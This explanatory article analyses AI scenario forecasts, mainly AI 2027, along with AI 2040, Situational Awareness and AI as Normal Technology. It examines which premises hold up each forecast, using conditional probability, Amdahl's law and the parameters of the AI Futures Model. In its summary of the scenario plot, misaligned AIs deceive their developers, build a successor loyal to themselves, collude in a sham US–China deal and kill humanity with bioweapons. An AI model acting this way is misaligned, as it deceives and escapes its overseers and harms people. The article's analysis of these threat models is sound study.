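# How keystone assumptions make AI scenario forecasts fail together

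## What is a scenario forecast, and when is an assumption a keystone?

A scenario is a story about how the future might go. Armies, oil companies and governments have used scenarios for decades to rehearse decisions, typically several at a time and without predicting which one will come true. A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed scenario that its authors offer as a prediction, not only as an illustration. Such forecasts have become a common way to argue about artificial intelligence, since a story with months and numbers in it is easier to picture and to prove wrong than a general claim that AI will change everything. A scenario forecast contains dozens of claims, most of which depend on a few shared premises, so they tend to come true or fail together.

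### AI 2027

The best-known example is AI 2027, which five authors published on 3 April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* got a surprising amount right. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster with a top ranking at the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

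Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote. They threw out the first version and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

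That aim makes AI 2027 a forecast, but some similar scenarios don't share it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes its AI scenarios as not predictive. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's next big story, imagines the US and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040, and presents this as what should happen, not what will.

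AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for the leading American AI company. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can help with AI research, which speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more computing power. By early 2026, its AIs have made this progress 50% faster than humans alone would manage. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 raises the pace to three times that of humans alone, and in February China steals a copy. The pace reaches four times the human rate in March, ten times in June, and about fifty times in September. Kokotajlo and colleagues mark this acceleration with four milestones.

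| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human engineer at an AI company, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
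| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A memo leaks to the press, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. The story splits at this decision.

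In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of the company and then of the government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a supposed peace deal that is really between themselves, and in mid-2030 the AI that results from it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds with models that reason in readable English. It still has superintelligence by April 2028, but this one follows the orders of a small committee of executives and officials.

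The authors thought the race ending was more plausible. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that they wrote another ending to see what success would look like, and because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending in which humanity needs much longer than a few months to solve alignment, but they could not come up with a geopolitical situation for it that seemed realistic.

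### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that its authors were confident about 2027, and several newspapers reported it that way. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, is largely an attempt to correct them. The confusion comes from mixing up two summaries of the same belief. The modal year, or mode, is the year in which a forecaster thinks an event is most likely to happen. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

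At publication, 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year, but the medians were later. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches top human experts across cognitive work, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024, and it slipped to 2028 only two months before publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that moving the whole plot back a year would have been a lot of work, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, about four in five of the futures the team had in mind would run slower.

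The most likely year for a technology to arrive can come before the median year, because arrival can slip by decades but cannot come earlier than today. The probabilities therefore bunch up in the early years and trail off in a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to 2026 or earlier, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 9% to 2030, and the remaining 37% to later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability passes 50% in 2029, so that is the median. The forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027. The most likely outcome can still have a low probability, just as Smith is the most common surname in the United States even though fewer than one American in a hundred has it.

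The same applies even more strongly to everything else in the story, because each added detail has more alternatives than a calendar year does. Lifland described a trade-off between detail and likelihood. On the big points (the timing, whether the AIs are misaligned, how far the government gets involved), the team tried to write what they thought most likely, but they then had to fill in specifics they knew were unlikely. For instance, they had to give the misaligned AIs a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls that they assigned the set they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

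Choosing the most likely outcome at every step can still produce a scenario that is probably wrong. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of some wild event. A scenario that always takes the most likely outcome would contain no wild events, because in any given month there probably won't be one. But AI 2027 had 33 months to cover between its publication and the end of 2027, and if the months are independent, the chance that none of them has a wild event is 0.97 to the power of 33, or about 37%. The scenario would then be wrong about this nearly two times in three. Lifland thought that the team had, if anything, included too few wild events, though each one they added would have given critics another improbable event to point at.

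The medians have kept moving, in both directions. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's AGI median was December 2030. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated Coder is a related milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The decisive year of the AI 2027 scenario has not begun yet. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on the quantities the scenario predicted ran at about 65% of its pace through 2025, and nearer 75% on data up to July 2026.

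### Marginal and conditional probability

A claim's marginal probability is its probability taken alone, and its conditional probability is its probability given that some other claim is true.

Suppose a village summer fair has a 20% chance of rain. The ice-cream stall has an 85% chance of losing money if it rains and a 10% chance if it stays dry. The marginal probability that the stall loses money is 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 25%. The conditional probability of a loss given rain is P(loss | rain) = P(loss and rain) / P(rain) = 0.17 / 0.20 = 85%. Someone deciding in May whether to rent the stall would use the 25%, then change to 85% if it was raining on the morning of the fair.

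Some of the most striking probabilities in AI 2027 are conditional. They concern takeoff, the period from full automation of AI research to superintelligence, although Kokotajlo and colleagues start it earlier, when a "superhuman coder" fully automates coding. Their probabilities for how quickly AI would get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A reader who sees a decent chance of superintelligence within the year and forgets this condition will be far more confident than the forecasters were. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that if the superhuman coder came later, they would expect the later milestones to take longer to reach, because difficulty in reaching the first milestone is evidence that the rest will be difficult too. Missing the first date would therefore delay the start of takeoff and also make a fast takeoff less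 likely.

### Two tests for a keystone

A keystone assumption is a premise on which many of a scenario's other claims depend, so that most of them fail if it is false. One way to look for a keystone is to suppose that a premise is false and use conditional probability to check whether each of the other claims becomes much more or less likely. The more claims that change, the more the scenario depends on the premise. A premise is worth worrying about only if many claims depend on it and it also has a substantial chance of being false.

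The clearest candidate for a keystone in AI 2027 is the assumption that AIs can speed up AI research enormously without a matching increase in computing power. Sceptics object that research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so even a datacentre full of brilliant AI researchers would be stuck waiting for hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, another post by Alexander, grants that this objection is "directionally correct" but argues that it is not enough to defeat the assumption, because researchers who are smarter or think faster get more out of the same chips. The AI 2027 team also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most expected some speed-up. In the scenario, small gains then compound into a takeoff of about a year.

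If this is wrong and chips are the limit, the dates from August 2027 onward no longer hold. Neither does the claim that open-source AI will not matter, because it assumes that the leaders' AIs pass from human level to superintelligence before open models, a year or two behind, can catch up. Alexander also expects safety to depend on a handful of company insiders because a public campaign or a new law would take too long, but a decade would be enough time for either. And AI would automate the economy gradually, instead of superintelligence arriving in an otherwise unchanged one. The support for the premise is a list of plausible mechanisms and a survey of people's guesses, which is some evidence but not enough to bring doubt close to zero. The premise therefore does badly on both tests, since much of the forecast depends on it and it could be false.

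Superpersuasion, the idea that an AI could be much more persuasive than any human, is uncertain but not a keystone. Alexander reports that the team argued about whether to include it and ended up only weakly predicting that it is possible. It may well be false, but the scenario would change very little if it were. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that their plot would work even if the AI lobbied no better than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, since it is telling officials things that many of them already want to believe. The exact goals of the misaligned AIs are also uncertain without being keystones, as is the type of contract that OpenBrain signs with the Pentagon, which Kokotajlo and colleagues picked for concreteness. Critics of scenarios often attack details like these because they are the easiest to doubt, but the story would still hold if the critics were right about them.

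Some assumptions are essential to a forecast but not seriously in doubt. AI 2027 assumes that AI companies want to automate their own research, and its scenario could not happen otherwise. But hardly anyone who follows the companies doubts this, so there is little to gain from worrying about it.

Some premises support only part of a scenario. In AI 2027, the AIs start thinking in "neuralese", streams of numbers passed around inside the model, whereas today's models reason in text that people can read. AI 2027 says that this might not happen, and that something with a similar effect might happen instead. It also says that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly honest English, the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of the takeover plot depends on this premise, but the timeline seems to depend on it much less.

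The count of affected claims is a rough measure, because anyone can inflate it by splitting one event into ten sentences.

 It works better when a reader weighs the claims, asking whether the parts that would change a decision are among those that fall.

A keystone can also fail in either direction, and either failure removes much of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat one year as roughly their median time for AIs to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything. They think it plausible that this goes up to five times slower or faster, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If it takes five years, the secrecy and haste that drive the plot are hard to sustain. If it takes ten weeks, there is hardly time for a safety team to gather its evidence, for a memo to leak or for a committee to meet, so the scene in which humans get to choose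 may never take place.

This is also why having two endings protects the forecast against being wrong less than it seems to. The endings start from roughly the same premises and differ over a vote and what the company does next. A reader who thinks the committee would vote to slow down can pick the slowdown ending, but neither ending fits the view that chips will hold back AI research, because both depend on the fast takeoff that comes before the vote.

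A reader of a scenario forecast should ask how likely the whole story is, how likely most of its claims are to fail together because one premise is wrong, and what a planner should do about it. The last question depends on more than credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. An improbable story can still deserve a large planning weight, meaning a large share of a planner's attention and resources, if the stakes are high and preparing in advance would help. RAND researchers devised a method for such cases, Assumption-Based Planning, in which the planner starts from the premises whose failure would make the plan fail.

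## Which premises hold up the main AI scenarios?

To find the premises that would make a scenario fail if they were false, a reader has to check what each event depends on. AI 2027 depends mainly on six premises.

- Computing power keeps growing, so that by 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of about ten million H100s, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit.
- AIs that master coding soon master the rest of AI research.
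- Automated research speeds up progress enormously, even though every experiment needs a share of a limited stock of chips.
- The most capable AIs are misaligned, and their developers don't notice or fix this in time.
- The US and China race each other, and each fears coming second.
- Defence lags behind attack. OpenBrain fails to keep thieves away from its models, and nobody can stop the weapons that a superintelligence designs.

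The table shows how nine events depend on these premises. "Yes" means the event would probably not happen in anything like its present form if the premise were false. "Later" means it could still happen, but behind schedule. The entries are judgements about the plot, since Kokotajlo and colleagues did not publish a map of this kind.

| Event | Compute grows | Coding leads to research | Research speeds up | AIs are misaligned | US–China race | Defence lags |
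|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 (February 2027) | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher (August 2027) | Later | Yes | Later | – | – | – |
| Open models and new laws come too late to matter | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned | Later | Yes | Later | Yes | – | – |
| Committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
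| Superintelligence (December 2027) | Later | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| American and Chinese AIs strike a deal (2029) | Later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AI kills almost everyone (2030) | Later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slowdown ending: a small committee commands superintelligence (2028) | Later | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |

Eight of the nine events, all but the theft of Agent-2, depend on coding ability leading to research ability and on automated research speeding up progress. Growth in computing power affects seven events but mostly changes when they happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, calculated the takeoff with no increase in training compute. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic response from a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, also praises the scenario for emphasizing AIs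 that improve AI.

### From coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. Their medians were about 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher (with a 15% chance that the coder would already qualify as a superhuman AI researcher), 19 years from there to the superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to superintelligence. These add up to about 118 years, though adding medians gives only a rough total.

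They then estimated that software would improve 5 times faster with AI help than without it at the first milestone, and 25, 250 and 2,000 times faster at the next three. At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of work takes about nine months, and at 250 times it takes four weeks. Because the multiplier rises during that work, their simulation gives a median of under four months. The multipliers shorten the whole takeoff from more than a century to about a year. Without them, superintelligence would arrive in the twenty-second century, or somewhat sooner if the supply of chips kept growing.

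The multipliers rest on thin evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. So they listed ways in which abundant coding could make better use of the chips, such as giving all of them to the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster) or catching bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2 times faster). The product of these guesses was 5.8, and they settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they turned to surveys of AI researchers. These gave 26 by one route and 24 by another, and they chose 25. But both routes include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, taken from a survey of eight people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

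The step from coding to research has its own difficulties. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would be a scientific problem that needs new methods, not just more engineering. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* (2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman listed the scenario's "active ingredients", and three of them concern this step. AIs have to become well-rounded, whereas today they are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. They have to learn almost everything inside the lab, without feedback from real use. And people have to build the first AI that can automate research without such an AI to help them. As an example of what labs miss, Newman describes a car park in San Francisco that Waymo rented for its self-driving cars. Nobody at the company seems to have foreseen that the cars would spend the nights there honking at one another.

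Lifland responds that long coding projects are themselves messy. A task that takes a human engineer months has few intermediate results that a computer can check, so an AI that masters such tasks must have learned judgement, which should transfer to other work. The argument is reasonable, but eight of the nine events depend on it. A similar argument supports the later step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* quotes a reply in which Lifland admitted that the team had not justified this step thoroughly because they had not got around to it.

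### The objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. So if AI made 99% of research instantaneous and the other 1% stayed the same, research could go at most 100 times faster. For research to go 2,000 times faster, at most 0.05% of the work could stay at the old pace, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

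Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) applies Amdahl's law to the scenario's multipliers. Besides coding, making a new model involves many activities, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and Newman expected some of them to resist automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if the experiments ran no faster. Newman granted that this can happen, but doubted that great skill at one activity could make up for slowness at all the others.

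Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the objection rested on a misreading of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher by definition beats the best humans at every task in AI research, including any that would otherwise slow down the rest. Remarks from Kokotajlo and Lifland supported this reading, and Newman withdrew the objection in its original form. Kokotajlo thought his team's analysis already allowed for bottlenecks, but he accepted that forecasts like theirs may suffer from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take.

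Greenblatt's answer is correct, but it moves the difficulty to an earlier point in the scenario. If the superhuman AI researcher has to be better than people at nearly everything, it is harder to build, and its developers have to build it without its help. A reader who shared Newman's doubts about the multipliers should now doubt the milestone dates and the estimates of how long humans alone would need to reach them.

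Under this definition, labs would also still be short of chips, which was the main objection in *Inference Magazine*'s review of AI 2027. Results from small experiments often fail to hold in large models, so a lab may have to test an idea at ten or twelve increasing scales before using it, and each test can take days or weeks. In the scenario, each automated coder has only about 25 H100s' worth of compute for experiments. The reviewer would rather bet on a lab with a sixth as many coders and 20% more chips for experiments, and guessed that superhuman coders would make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, instead of 5 times.

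In the discussion of Newman's post, Greenblatt agreed that chips could be a serious bottleneck. But he guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses them perhaps ten times better than the median one, so an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that multiplicative gap would use them 100 times better than the best employee. He thinks this extrapolation is reasonable because he sees no sign of diminishing returns within the human range. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore depend on extending a trend among people to AIs far beyond any person. The evidence is better for the early part of the takeoff, which only requires that AIs as good as the best human researchers would help a lot.

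The AI Futures Project has revised this premise. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the team's forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years, largely because the team expected less help from AIs that could not yet fully automate coding. The team later moved its dates earlier.

### Misalignment, the race and defence

The other premises affect fewer events, but they determine who survives. If the AIs turn out to be aligned, the race ending no longer follows, but the slowdown ending's small committee could still end up with enormous power. In its response, MIRI treats the race ending as the only realistic one and the slowdown ending as full of miracles. Only the slowdown ending assumes that a company can solve alignment within months, and Kokotajlo does not expect this either. In excerpts from his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, published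 by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that the AIs would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions, and that a few months would probably not be enough to prevent it.

The arms race depends partly on the speed-up. The *Inference Magazine* reviewer points out that the race depends on small leads in AI growing into huge ones, which happens only if the multipliers are large, and on a huge lead giving one country a decisive advantage over every other. The reviewer thinks that great powers care more about stability than the scenario allows, and would be frightened by the prospect of such an advantage even if it were their own. But countries may start a race just because they believe a lead will be decisive, even if they are wrong.

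The best-known objection to the scenario's treatment of defence is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, expects AI to arrive more slowly than in the scenario, but he sets that aside and objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves does not improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

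In one scenario, AI releases biological weapons that spread silently and kill almost everyone. Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop measles, which spreads from each patient to perhaps 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where software developers could use AI to find their own bugs first, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AIs advise them. The defences don't have to be perfect, since a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from trying. But Buterin admits that they work only if the leading AI does not control everyone's security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does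 not control what everyone reads.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI backed by a rival company could foil any particular attack, but argued that no such AI would exist. By that stage of the AI 2027 scenario, power has become too concentrated, and a six-month lead is probably too long for a rival to make up. The best AIs everywhere are also misaligned, so people would be relying for defence on the same AIs that threaten them. In the comments, the researcher Tom Davidson disagreed that the lead would be decisive, saying that six months might not matter much because factories and equipment take years to build. Kokotajlo also granted that reality would probably be messier than the clean massacre in his team's scenario, and that slower timelines would leave more room for defence.

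How weak defence is depends largely on the other premises. If takeoff takes a decade, or if one leading company builds an aligned AI, Buterin's picture of defence becomes much more plausible. If neither happens, his objection removes the neat extinction scene from AI 2027, but humanity still faces a stronger opponent. Showing that people could survive a plague doesn't refute the scenario, because defence matters to only two of the events in the table.

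### Scenarios with other keystones

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, came ten months before AI 2027 and shares its central premises. Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and found it plausible that AIs could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of them might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. His argument depends more on growth in computing power than AI 2027's does, because he got his date by extending the trends. He expected most of the gains to come this decade, since spending cannot keep multiplying for long. He also thought alignment was solvable, so misalignment matters less to his story than China does. Much of his advice, from tightening security at the labs to starting a government AI project, assumes that a lead in superintelligence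 would be militarily decisive. If it would not be, the case for winning a race is much weaker, even if every date is right.

AI 2040, in which the US and China delay superintelligence, adds a political keystone assumption to the technical ones in AI 2027. It projects that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls joint regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". The two governments would control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The team thinks this could account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

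The deal must be verifiable, and both governments must want it. AI 2040 gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Such low odds would be a serious weakness in a forecast, but AI 2040 is a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he thinks it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Both of the group's scenarios depend on how much chips matter to AI progress. In its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research compute would make takeoff about six times slower. This is compatible with AI 2027, since a one-year takeoff on a large stock of chips could become a six-year takeoff on a tenth of it. But if chips matter much less than this, a hidden 1.5% of chips might be enough for a secret project, which would undermine AI 2040. If they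 matter much more, the takeoff in AI 2027 slows down. The AI 2040 deal also carries a danger that Davidson calls "dry tinder". The world keeps building data centres while it holds AI back, so if the deal broke down, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo proposes destroying the new data centres in that event, but this would need cooperation from governments that had just stopped cooperating.

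The sceptical scenario also depends on a keystone assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to get much out of electric power, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people and institutions set the pace at which a technology takes effect, so they can accept that AI models will improve quickly. If that assumption is false, they have less reason to expect that jobs will change gradually, that ordinary oversight will keep people in control, and that societies can adapt as problems appear.

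AI research is an awkward case for AI 2027's most prominent rival, which expects slow adoption. An AI company can use its own tools the day it builds them, with no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy, so the usual reasons for slow adoption are weakest where AI 2027 needs adoption to be fast. The rival's best reply is that AIs still have to learn from the outside world, which is also why Newman doubts that everything can be done in the lab. The two forecasts therefore depend heavily on opposite answers to whether AI research can speed up without waiting on the outside world.

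AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast could each be half right. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates the bottlenecks that might slow AI progress from those, such as factory building and regulation, that might slow the automation of the economy. AI 2027 depends on the first kind being weak, and then has superintelligence overcome the second kind in about a year. Alexander is sceptical of that last step, citing Willow Run, the American bomber factory of the Second World War, which took three years to reach a bomber an hour even with almost unlimited money and government support. If AI research speeds up but the economy is slow to automate, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about hospitals and factories for several years but badly wrong about AI progress. Their confidence in ordinary oversight would probably be the first of their assumptions to fail.

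## How far can one number move the forecast date?

Readers can only judge by eye which premises a story depends on, but with a numerical model, anyone can change one input, run the model again and see how far the dates move. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has 33 such inputs, or parameters, and visitors to its public website can adjust the most important ones. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing just one parameter could move the date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AIs can handle is easier or harder than the last.

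### How the AI Futures Model works

The model's main measure of AI capability is effective compute, the computing power that developers would need to train an equally good AI using the methods available on a fixed date. If a lab trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold.

To forecast Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute it would take, using METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Horizons doubled about every seven months for most of the period METR has tracked, and perhaps every four months more recently. The team converts this trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends it until the horizon is long enough that an AI could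 replace a company's coders. The effective compute at that point is the team's estimate.

The length required is a matter of opinion. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years and Lifland's was 125. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the team's forum post about the model, Kwa called both figures "complete overkill", arguing that a shortage of experiments and good judgement would be holding research back well before AIs could handle such tasks. Kokotajlo has since cut his figure to one year, a change the AI Futures Project attributed to how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was.

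AIs take over coding gradually, along an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at Automated Coder. As their share rises, they speed up research. This raises effective compute, which lets them take over more coding. But faster coding helps less and less as chips for experiments run short.

After Automated Coder, the important quantity is research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. The team assumes by default that one of the very best human researchers gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. An AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and when it matches the best human's, the AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher.

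### When improvement feeds on itself

The last stage depends on whether better AIs improve research faster than research gets harder. In the model, software efficiency *S* grows at a rate of *R* / *S*^β. *R* is research effort, which is taste multiplied by the rate at which the lab completes experiments, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Suppose that AIs do all the research, and that chip supply and coding quality stay fixed, so only taste improves. Each time software efficiency doubles, new ideas get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β, while better taste multiplies it by 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If *m* is greater than β, progress keeps getting faster, and the team calls this a taste-only singularity.

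In the median case with Lifland's estimates, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19% and makes further progress about 24% harder. With taste alone, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take about 20% longer than the one before. But the gap between *m* and β is small compared with the uncertainty about them, and *m* is larger in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the model behind AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the last.

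In the full model, a lab can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity because its supply of chips keeps growing. The median simulation takes about five years to go from Automated Coder to superintelligence, a much slower takeoff than in AI 2027.

### One input, several milestones

In the model, the predicted dates for Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence all depend on effective compute, so anything that slows its growth tends to delay all three.

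Some inputs also change the time between milestones. Lifland found that in 35% of the simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the doublings shorten faster than in the AI 2027 model, roughly twice the share among all simulations. Some of this link comes from the team's deliberate assumption that when AIs improve quickly at coding, they are also likely to improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival should go with a fast takeoff. He suggests that if full automation comes late, the world will have so many chips by then that takeoff could be extremely fast.

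In the thread under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa reported that changing the difficulty of successive time-horizon doublings also changed the forecast time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. That time was 2.7 years if each doubling was 10% easier than the last, and more than four years if every doubling was equally hard. This surprised him because the team had described time horizons as mattering only up to Automated Coder.

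Lifland guessed that the parameter delayed the start of takeoff until chip supply was growing more slowly. To test this, he made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, which put Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. He then undid that change and instead lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months, which put them in December 2039 and February 2044, again four years and two months apart. The two changes delayed takeoff to about the same date and made it equally long, which supports his guess. He thought the parameter could also affect takeoff's length by changing how gradually AIs take over coding, but that chips mattered more.

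So a single wrong premise about time horizons could make the team misjudge both the date of Automated Coder and the length of takeoff. A critic who scored these as two independent errors would count one mistake twice.

### A worked example

Changing one parameter can move the forecast date by two decades. Suppose an AI can handle one-hour tasks today, its time horizon takes six months to double the first time, and it will be able to replace coders once it can handle 2,000-hour tasks, each about a working year. Getting from 1 hour to 2,000 takes about 11 doublings.

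If every doubling takes six months, the AI needs 66 months for 11 doublings. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (6 months, then 5.4, then 4.9 and so on), it needs about 41. In general, *n* doublings take *t*(1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*) months, where *t* is the length of the first doubling in months (here 6) and *d* is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before (here 0.9). Forecasters call this growth superexponential because it is faster than exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant.

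The table gives the number of months for several values of *d*, and for a target 100 times as long.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 2,000-hour tasks | 200,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer (*d* = 1.1) | 111 | 261 |
| The same (*d* = 1) | 66 | 106 |
| 5% shorter (*d* = 0.95) | 52 | 71 |
| 10% shorter (*d* = 0.9) | 41 | 51 |

If every doubling of the time horizon takes six months, raising the requirement for Automated Coder from a one-year to a 100-year horizon delays the forecast by 40 months. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the same change adds only about 10 months, and no finite target can take more than 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months to reach. The choice of horizon therefore matters little to a forecaster who is sure of superexponential growth, but a great deal to one who thinks growth might be exponential.

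So the influence of *d* depends on the other parameters. It affects more doublings under Lifland's 125-year requirement than under a shorter one. When Kokotajlo switched his own version to exponential growth and changed nothing else, the forecast for Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the pace since 2024, the forecast was 2030. However, he doubted whether he should keep everything else fixed, since someone who believes in exponential growth probably has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and may want a different requirement for Automated Coder too.

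The example uses calendar time, whereas the AI Futures Model counts doublings in effective compute. This makes delays longer because the team expects growth in computing power to slow, so doublings that slip into the 2030s would take more time.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the earlier model, which was behind AI 2027. That model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, with each doubling 10% easier than the last. titotal objected that the choice of curve had little theory or data behind it, and that many other curves fit METR's measurements about as well but implied very different futures. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data but defended its choice in December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

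One of titotal's objections follows from the formula above. As *n* grows, the total time approaches *t* / (1 − *d*), which doesn't depend on the AI's current time horizon. The earlier model had a median first doubling of 4.5 months, so its curve would reach infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, even if the AI's current horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This looks absurd, and titotal took it as a sign of a problem with the model.

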